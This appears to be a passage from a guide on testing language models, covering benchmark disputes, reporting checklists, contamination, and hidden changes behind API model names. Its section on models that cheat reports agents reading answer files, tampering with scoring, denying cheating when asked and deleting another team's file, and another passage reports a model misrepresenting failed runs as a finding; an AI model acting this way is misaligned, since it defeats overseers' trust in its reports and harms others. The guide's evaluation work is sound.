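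The claim that GPT-4 lost the ability to recognise primes fails, mainly because there is no good evidence that it had the ability in March. Its behaviour did change a great deal, however. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same when they tried it. The instruction had raised the March snapshot's score on the revised test from 59.6 to 84.0 percent but made no difference in June, so a company that had built software around that prompt would have had good reason to complain.

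Narayanan and Kapoor argued more generally that a model gets its abilities from its main round of training, which is too expensive to repeat, while cheaper later training changes how it behaves. If so, the June model could still do whatever the March model could. That is plausible, but their test on composites doesn't show it. They would have needed a prompt that raised the June model's score on the revised test to the March model's.

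The same paper had a similar problem with programming. Chen and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it would run exactly as written, and the June snapshot had started adding text around its code. A user posted a regrading of 50 programming exercises in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The March snapshot had solved 26. The June snapshot had solved 5 by the original grading but 35 with the extra text removed, so its code had probably improved. The original result was still right that a program expecting bare code would have broken in June.

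### Apple's puzzles

The second dispute began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper on models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked them.

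Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less intermediate text, although they were far from their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

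Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied with three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the reply contained errors that Lawsen later corrected.

One objection was that some full solutions were too long for the token limit. Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move, so a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000. Models also sometimes stopped early on purpose. In one reply that Lawsen quoted, the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long.

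Another objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included these unsolvable cases and counted them as failures by the models.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy. He admitted that he had run too few trials to give firm statistics.

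In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but defended the rest. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer fits easily within the limit, and they usually made their first mistake early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. In River Crossing, the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. On the use of programs, they replied that code for these puzzles is probably in the training data, so reproducing it is little evidence of whether a model can reason. They compared allowing programs to letting a student use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

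Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both puzzles on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials for each size. To keep answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time in the Tower of Hanoi. The model still struggled at about eight disks, which supports Shojaee and colleagues. The River Crossing results count against them. When given only puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

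Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both since replaced. Accuracy dropped sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than half. The researchers took the sharp drop as a sign that the models were matching patterns, because they expected real step-by-step reasoning to get worse gradually.

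That inference doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi, as a formula in their own paper shows. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of a perfect solution is roughly

p^(2^n − 1)

A model that follows the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi but makes an average of one mistake per thousand moves would solve eight disks 77 percent of the time, ten disks 36 percent and twelve disks less than 2 percent. Its success rate falls sharply because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

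Occasional slips at a constant rate per move can't fully explain the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. If its success rate there was 98 percent, a constant slip rate would predict about 85 percent at eight disks, and Shojaee and colleagues found far less than that. So individual moves seem to get harder as the puzzle grows, perhaps because the model loses track of where the disks are. *LEAD* (2026) describes a better test, which gives the model the solution method and makes it write down the position after every move. A tester can then tell a badly chosen move from a good move that the model recorded wrongly.

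Part of Apple's claim has therefore held up. Several models from 2025 could not reliably write out a correct Tower of Hanoi solution of a few hundred moves without help, even though they had room to. The results for the largest puzzles did not hold up, and the River Crossing results reflect particular boats and models much more than large puzzles in general. The broad conclusion about reasoning is an absence claim, and these tests covered too few conditions to support it. A model that can write and run a short program can get a 15-disk puzzle solved. A tester should allow code when testing whether the model can get the disks moved, but not when testing how well it follows a long procedure unaided.

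### Questions to put to a paper

After their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor drew up VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 things that a paper testing a model should report. They also cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, who checked 159 papers on medical uses of language models, published in leading journals between late 2022 and mid-2024. Most of the questions below come from VERSIO-AI, and the figures from Ko and colleagues show how often a reader could expect an answer.

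1. Which exact version of the model did the authors test, when, and through what kind of access? In the medical papers, 96.9 percent gave the version but only 50.9 percent gave the date. Without a date, an endpoint's name may not identify the model.
2. Did the same company already offer a stronger model, and do the authors explain why they didn't use it?
3. Is the conclusion about this model, the best models of the time, or AI in general?
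4. Was reasoning switched on, and at what effort?
5. What tools and scaffold did the model have? Only 6.3 percent of the medical papers said whether it could search the web.
6. What was the exact prompt? It appeared in 49.1 percent of the papers. Different wording might have brought out a better performance.
7. How many times did the authors run each item, and with what sampling settings? Only 15.1 percent of the papers clearly explained how they had handled randomness, and without that a reader can't tell a stable result from a lucky run.
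8. What did the authors compare the model with? A score of 70 percent on medical questions means little until we know how doctors do on the same questions.
9. Could the model have seen the questions and answers during training? Only 13.2 percent of the papers reported whether their test data were independent of the training data.

A paper can report nearly all of this and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues named the snapshots, gave the temperature and published their prompts and the models' replies, but their first test contained only primes. Their detailed reporting let Narayanan and Kapoor find the mistake quickly. The two disputes suggest three further questions about the test itself: what a program would score if it always gave the same answer, whether every item has a solution, and whether the grader ever rejects a good answer because of its format or length. Reading twenty of the failed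 replies is often enough to answer the last question.

Medical researchers have their own checklists. Ko and colleagues used one called MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Park, Suh and colleagues have since updated in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (2025). *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) is another, based on an international consensus. VERSIO-AI, which is still a draft, is for tests of existing models in any field. Its two published versions differ on which omissions should lead a journal to reject a paper outright. One requires the model version, the scope of the claim and the reasoning mode, and the other requires the model version and the test date. For a test through an API, a careful reader would want all four.

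An author writing up a test can use the same list. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting the version, scope and reasoning mode takes about two sentences of a methods section. The best time to go through the list is before the first call, because dates, settings and raw replies are easy to save during a test but may be impossible to recover once the provider has withdrawn the snapshot.

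## Stating the claim and building the test items

Before the first call, a tester has to write down which results would count against the claim. Otherwise, almost any result can be explained away. Someone who says that language models "can't do arithmetic" can dismiss a correct multiplication by saying that the numbers were too easy or, if they were hard, that the model must have used a calculator. People who claim the opposite can excuse wrong answers just as easily.

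A good practice case is the exact multiplication of two random six-digit numbers, such as 483,917 × 726,054. Although few people need a language model to do this unaided, a tester can generate as many new items as they like, a computer can check every answer (here 351,349,873,518), and guessing the right answer is practically impossible.

### A claim that a test could refute

A testable claim might read: "If this snapshot has to answer immediately, without tools, it gives the exact product of two random whole numbers between 100,000 and 999,999 at least 90 percent of the time." This specifies the task, the range of inputs, the permitted aids, the success criterion and the required rate. Without the range, a supporter could cite 20 × 30 and a critic could cite two fifty-digit numbers. They could also argue about whether "roughly 351 billion" was right if the claim didn't require the exact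 product.

The tester also has to decide which results would change their mind. With 100 items, they might decide that fewer than 85 correct answers would refute the claim, 95 or more would support it, and anything in between would leave it open. The right cut-offs depend on the number of items.

All this is best settled before testing, because afterwards a tester can easily find reasons to exclude a disappointing item. Gringras and Salahshoor registered the predictions for their audit in advance on the Open Science Framework, a public website where researchers file their plans. When the data didn't support their prediction about papers with negative conclusions, they could not quietly drop it. For a small test, a dated email to a colleague serves the same purpose.

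The permitted aids need particular care. Suppose the model has to answer in one pass, meaning here that it writes the product immediately, with no working. Children learn to multiply from right to left because of the carrying, but a model writes from left to right, so it must get the first digits right before writing the later ones, even though carries from further right can change them.

With reasoning, the model can write out long multiplication, which for two six-digit numbers means computing 36 single-digit products and then adding six rows. The task then mostly tests whether the model can follow a long procedure without making a mistake. If the work took 70 steps and the model got each one right 99 percent of the time, it would reach the correct product only about half the time (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). At 99.9 percent per step, it would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

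With a code tool, the model can write a one-line program, "print(483917 * 726054)", and have a computer run it. The model only has to copy the two numbers into the program and the result into its answer.

The claim that a model can multiply six-digit numbers means different things depending on whether the model must answer in one pass or can use a code tool, because it could easily fail without the tool and succeed with it. A bookkeeper who wants correct totals should allow the tool. A researcher who wants to know what the network computes by itself should require one pass, which is possible only if the API lets the caller switch reasoning off.

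### Choosing the items

A random number generator avoids the patterns, such as 123,456, that people tend to pick when they type in numbers themselves. If the tester saves the generator's seed, the starting value that determines the whole sequence, others can recreate the items. Some items will be easy. For example, about one pair in five includes a number ending in zero. The tester should leave the easy items in, because the claim is about random numbers.

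*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are published sets of test items with a scoring rule, and found that only 17.1 percent drew any of their items at random. It uses AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, to show how other ways of choosing items can mislead. The exam's numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model does with larger numbers.

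For most tasks, nobody can generate items with a formula. A clinic that wants to test how well a model writes letters to patients, for example, could instead draw 100 cases at random from last year's files and remove anything that identifies the patients.

Using a published benchmark saves the work of building test items and lets the tester compare scores with other people's. But its items may be in the training data, and the benchmark itself may be flawed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one and judged three to be flawed. The other four lacked enough information for a verdict.

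Items should range from easy to hard. For multiplication, the tester could start with two-digit numbers and go up to eight digits. If the model fails on two-digit numbers, the problem is probably in the prompt or the grader. The results on longer numbers show whether six digits is well within the model's range or close to its limit. The tester also has to check that the items meant to be harder are harder, since the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty in Apple's River Crossing puzzles.

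Altered versions of an item can expose a shortcut, as in Harding and Sharadin's addition example. If the item asks for 483,917 times 726,054, raising the first number by one should raise the product by 726,054, and swapping the two numbers should leave it unchanged. Bean and colleagues also recommend rewording questions. Human exams seldom ask the same question in several ways, but small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

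When the tester gives the model a product and asks whether it is correct, half of the products should be wrong. Otherwise, a model that always answers "yes" will look skilled, as GPT-4 did on the test that contained only primes. If the wrong products are random 12-digit numbers, a program that checks only the last digit will accept every correct product and reject 90 percent of the wrong ones, scoring 95 percent. If the tester instead makes each wrong product by swapping two different digits in the middle of the correct one, the same program will score 50 percent.

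### Baselines and grading

A score means little without something to compare it with. Guessing gets 25 percent right on questions with four options, 50 percent on balanced yes-or-no questions, and almost nothing on six-digit multiplication. Even someone who knew the first three digits and the last digit of a 12-digit product would have a one in 100 million chance of guessing the other eight. If a shortcut exists, such as checking the last digit, the tester should also score the shortcut, because it may do far better than guessing.

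A human baseline is a fair comparison only if the people work under conditions similar to the model's. They should do arithmetic in their heads if the model answers in one pass, use pencil and paper if it reasons, and use a calculator if it has a code tool. Only 32.4 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. The Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, includes one. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8 percent of the projects.

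A program can grade multiplication, but the tester has to decide which answers it accepts. A model may write the product with commas, with spaces or at the end of a sentence, and a grader that compares every character would mark all of these wrong. A grader that accepted anything within 1 percent would be too lenient, because it would pass every answer that a model got by first rounding both numbers to three significant digits. In the example, rounding gives 484,000 × 726,000 = 351,384,000,000, which is off by 34 million.

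Exact matching is the most common scoring method. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used it at least in part, and they advise testing the answer format separately. For multiplication, the tester could ask the model only to copy a 12-digit number in the required form. If it can't, some of its wrong answers may not be arithmetic errors.

Letters, essays and designs need a judge. A second model can grade them cheaply, but it may have biases, so the tester should compare its grades with a person's on a sample. Bean and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4o mini to screen papers for their review. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, its F1 score, which falls when the screener misses relevant papers or lets irrelevant ones through, was 84 percent. Human judges also disagree. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and agreement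 averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Empty and cut-off replies should have their own category. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye describe asking GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the reply length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

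### Contamination

Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data, so the model may be able to answer from memory. Developers gather so much text from the internet that this can happen by accident.

A model is very unlikely to have memorized the answer to a random six-digit multiplication. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so even if the training data contained a billion of them with their products, a random item would be among them only about once in 800 draws. The model may have been trained on other six-digit multiplications, but this doesn't undermine the test, because learning to multiply from examples still counts as being able to multiply.

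An outsider can check a published benchmark for contamination by naming it and asking the model for items from it, or by giving the model the start of an item and measuring how closely its continuation matches the original. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, point out that some closed models filter out text too similar to their training data. Both methods also detect only near-complete memorisation, although training on an item can help a model that can't recite it. A model that recites a long, distinctive item word for word has almost certainly seen it, but failure to recite an item doesn't show that the model hasn't seen it.

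Benchmark makers can prepare for this by putting a canary string, a long random code, into every copy of the file. A model that can complete the code has almost certainly seen the file.

A tester can also write new items of the same kind and compare scores on the new and old items. Bean and colleagues cite such a comparison for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and take the models' much lower scores on the new questions as a likely sign of contamination. That inference depends on the new questions being no harder than the old ones, and the best way to check is to give both sets to people.

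### Sending private items through an API

A test kept off the internet can still end up in training data, because the tester has to send its items to the provider. Balloccu and colleagues tried to measure how much test material had reached OpenAI this way. Of the 255 papers they collected from ChatGPT's first year, 212 had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Of these, 90 had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what users typed. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including almost all of the samples in more than half of the datasets.

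These figures show how much data OpenAI could have used for training, but nobody outside the company knows how much it did use. They are also rough. They may be too high because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had submitted a whole dataset unless their paper mentioned taking a sample, or too low because unpublished experiments could not be counted.

Leaving out the answers gives only limited protection. Balloccu and colleagues cite evidence that further training on questions with instructions can improve a model's performance even without the answers. Some of the papers they reviewed also supplied the answers, either as worked examples in the prompt or because they used ChatGPT as a grader.

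The API was safer than the website at the time, because OpenAI had promised not to train on text that customers sent through it. But that promise dated only from March 2023, and the earlier policy had allowed training on API data too. A tester should therefore read the provider's current policy before sending anything, and should not use a consumer chat app to try out prompts for a private test. It also makes sense to keep the answers on the tester's own computer and to hold back some items for a later test.

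Commercial testers face the same problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, uses items that the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. For a closed model, that secrecy still depends on what the provider does with the text it receives. Our multiplication test avoids this problem because the tester can replace the old pairs with new ones. A set of 200 legal questions that took a lawyer a month to write is much harder to replace.

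### Models that cheat

A model can pass a test item from memory, by luck or because the grader is lenient. If it has tools, it may also pass without doing the task. In the multiplication test, for example, a model with a code tool might open an answer file the tester left in the same folder.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much this can distort a score. He gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a secret piece of text called a flag. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the test's own files. On average, models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they passed without cheating only 26.1 percent of the time. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, and one found it in just 0.3 percent of the logs from the same benchmark.

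With the strictest of Kouremetis's prompts, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

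In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on more ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts a model as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or does something it had no permission to do. In one run, a model asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Gray Swan's tracker.

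| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A tester can't use these rates to correct a score on another test, because how often a model cheats depends on the task and on what the model can access. The rates do show that two models with the same pass rate may differ greatly in how often they cheated. The remedy is to keep the answers off any machine the model can use, to block the internet unless the claim allows it, and to read the logs of successful runs as well as failed ones.

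### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even if every success is genuine, the test may not measure what people take it to measure. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity when its scores are good evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. A high score on random six-digit multiplication problems is good evidence that a model can multiply six-digit numbers. Publishing that score as a measure of "mathematical ability" would mislead readers, because a model could earn it without being able to prove a theorem.

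Bean and colleagues' review focused on construct validity. For it, 29 experts read papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and those may be better or worse.

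Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but they are more doubtful of it as a test of logical reasoning. A model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reasoning, the reading or the arithmetic failed. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and having the grader calculate the result.

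Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported on six models that had attempted tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements.

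A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer versions of both and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A high index score may not carry over to a particular job, partly because it can hide different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found this with the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks that called for judgment.

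Epoch's tasks are a small sample of one organisation's work (the October round had 11), so the results at a law firm or a hospital might be quite different. An employer choosing between two models would do better to give both a random selection of its own past assignments and have someone grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

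## Finding out which system answers your calls

Every API call contains a model's name, but the provider decides which weights, instructions, filters and machines handle the call, and can change any of them between calls. In 2020, AI Dungeon players got replies from two models without knowing it. API users have more control than those players had, but they still can't see what is running.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on checking large language models for unfairness, distinguishes two kinds of change. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered. Either can happen without any sign in the response.

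### Names that move

An alias is a name, like OpenAI's "chat-latest", that the provider can point at a new model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common programming mistakes, lists relying on an alias as one of them, because the program's behaviour can then change without any change to its code.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek openly changes the model behind a fixed API name. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) reports that the September version of "deepseek-flash" scored 36.8 percent, without tools, on HLE, a set of very hard academic questions. On 17 October, DeepSeek put a new version behind the same name, and that one scored 42.6 percent. Two colleagues who tested "deepseek-flash" a few days apart, one before the change and one after, could have mistaken the difference between the models for a difference between their prompts.

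An old model name can also keep working after the model is retired. When DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September 2026, it temporarily sent calls for "deepseek-v4-flash" to the newer V4.1 Flash, so a program that used the old name kept getting replies and no error. DeepSeek had planned to do the same with its larger V4 Pro, but kept that model running after users asked for it (DeepSeek, 2026).

A move like this can greatly affect results on a narrow task. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes asking GPT models the same questions about the electronic properties of materials over 18 months. After an endpoint change on 20 November 2024, the size of the errors shifted sharply within a day.

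Sometimes one name covers two models from the start. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of replies. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), first reported this as the released model's rank, then corrected himself because Meta's announcement had credited the score to "an experimental chat version". In a statement Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's replies were longer and more heavily formatted. When LMArena added the released model, a user found it in 32nd place, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025).

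Using a dated snapshot prevents most of these problems, though not all. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude name that Anthropic documents as fixed, with no later updates to its weights or configuration, but the model's behaviour still drifted. It began to refuse two questions about veterinary medicine, and one of the study's measures halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. Its use of reasoning also changed. In June it reasoned before answering in 59 percent of runs. When the researchers later requested maximum effort, it reasoned in every run but produced only about 80 percent as much reasoning in total as in June. They concluded that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because no API setting controls the software that serves it.

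### Routers

A router is a program that reads each prompt and chooses which model will answer it. OpenAI put one in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, the router assigned prompts to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. Part of the router then failed for much of a day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result.

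Some of the people who called GPT-5 a disappointment that day had probably used a weaker variant and described it accurately. They couldn't easily have known which model was answering, and in an update that Willison also reproduced, Altman promised to make this clearer. A tester should name a specific variant in the API where the provider offers one, and treat results from a product with a router as results for the whole product.

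### Hidden instructions

A product's hidden instructions, or system prompt, can lower a score without any change to the model. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to limit the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic had found no harm from that instruction in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. It had reversed all three changes by 20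 April.

None of this affected the API, so a tester calling the same model directly during those weeks could have found nothing wrong, even though users of the tool were right to complain.

Testers can sometimes detect hidden text in a prompt from its token count. Most APIs report how many tokens the prompt contained, and if a ten-word question counts as 900 tokens, someone has added instructions to it. If the model's weights are available for anyone to download, testers can calculate the expected count exactly.

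### Safety filters

A safety filter can block a reply or send the request to a different model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may send requests that look like hacking to GPT-5.2 instead of the model the user chose. In February 2026, a user noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different, so they turned on the tool's logs. The responses listed their model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", according to the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A security benchmark run under those conditions would have counted some of GPT-5.2's failures against GPT-5.3-Codex.

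The API has different safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious requests can produce an error with the code "cyber_policy", which for some customers can occur in the middle of a reply. Repeated suspicious requests can lead to a temporary loss of access for the whole organisation. Like empty replies, these errors should not count as wrong answers. OpenAI also says that the model behind an alias can depend on the customer's access, so two laboratories may request the same alias and test different models.

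### Compressed weights and other people's servers

Running a large model is expensive, and one way to save money is to quantize it, or round its weights so that each takes up less memory. A weight stored in 32 bits might be cut to 8 or even 4. The quantized model is slightly different and often a little worse, but it has the same name.

The risk is greatest with open-weight models, because many companies host them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Only two disclosed any technique that would alter the replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found that "the same model" can behave differently from one host to another. A benchmark score from one host may therefore not hold for another.

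Resellers of closed models are a more serious worry. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged OpenAI's official price for GPT-5 while its replies matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. It also sold what it called Gemini 2.0 Flash for about seven times the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the replies matched the newer and cheaper 2.5. A substitution can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. It is safest to buy access from the developer or from a host that the developer names as a partner.

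### Settings that do nothing

Some APIs now reject a temperature setting with an error, so the tester knows it had no effect. A host that accepts the setting and ignores it is harder to detect. Gao and colleagues requested temperature 1 from every host, and Perplexity's replies were suspiciously alike. In three continuations of a passage about a book, Perplexity's version of Llama gave the same publisher and the year 1988 each time. Of three continuations from the original weights, one gave 1981, one gave 1990 and one gave no year. A lower temperature than requested would produce this pattern, but other changes could too.

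A tester can check whether the temperature setting works by sending one open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the replies are equally varied, the setting probably does nothing. Reasoning effort needs a similar check, because the customer pays for intermediate text that the API may not show. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a statistical audit for this. A cruder check is to compare the number of reasoning tokens billed at low and high effort, though that relies on the provider's own count.

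### Faults that nobody intended

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that made Claude's replies worse for several weeks. From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but the share rose after a routine change on 29 August and peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. In the third, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one.

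Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside tester would have had little chance of seeing it in an average score. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally got 80 percent of some items right and only 60 percent on the wrong servers. With 16 percent of calls misdirected, its score would be

0.84 × 80 + 0.16 × 60 = 76.8 percent

On a test of 100 items, chance alone often moves a score by more than those 3.2 points. The misrouting also affected users unevenly, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. One tester could have had many requests misdirected while another had none. On Amazon's service, the share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18 percent, far below the share on Anthropic's own service.

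Spreading a test over several days keeps one bad hour from determining the result. Reading the replies also helps, because a stray Thai word is easier to spot than a three-point drop in the score.

### Why temperature zero does not fix the reply

The same prompt often produces different replies at temperature 0, even though there is no random draw. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

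This happens because a computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if it adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it starts with 10^20, subtracts 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A server saves time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which can slightly change the scores the model gives to tokens. A customer's reply can therefore vary with how many other people are using the service. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can decide which comes first, and one different token may change the rest of the text.

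Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Customers also can't install the software on a provider's server. So one changed reply at temperature 0 is no evidence that the provider has changed the model. Detecting a change of model requires many replies and a way to compare them.

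### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test. Testers collect one set of replies from a source they trust, such as the original weights running on their own machine, and another from the endpoint, using the same prompts and settings. They then check whether a single system could plausibly have produced both sets. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia for the model to continue, with about ten replies per prompt from each source.

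Next, the tester needs a measure of how similar two replies are. Checking for exact matches is useless for long texts, which almost never repeat. Gao and colleagues instead line up two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, when the API returns only text):

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where y_i = y′_i

The distance between the two sets, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

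D = (average k within the trusted set) + (average k within the endpoint's set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

Suppose two trusted replies agree at 12 positions on average, two endpoint replies agree at 15, and a trusted reply and an endpoint reply agree at 10. Then D = 12 + 15 − (2 × 10) = 7. If the same system had produced all the replies, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

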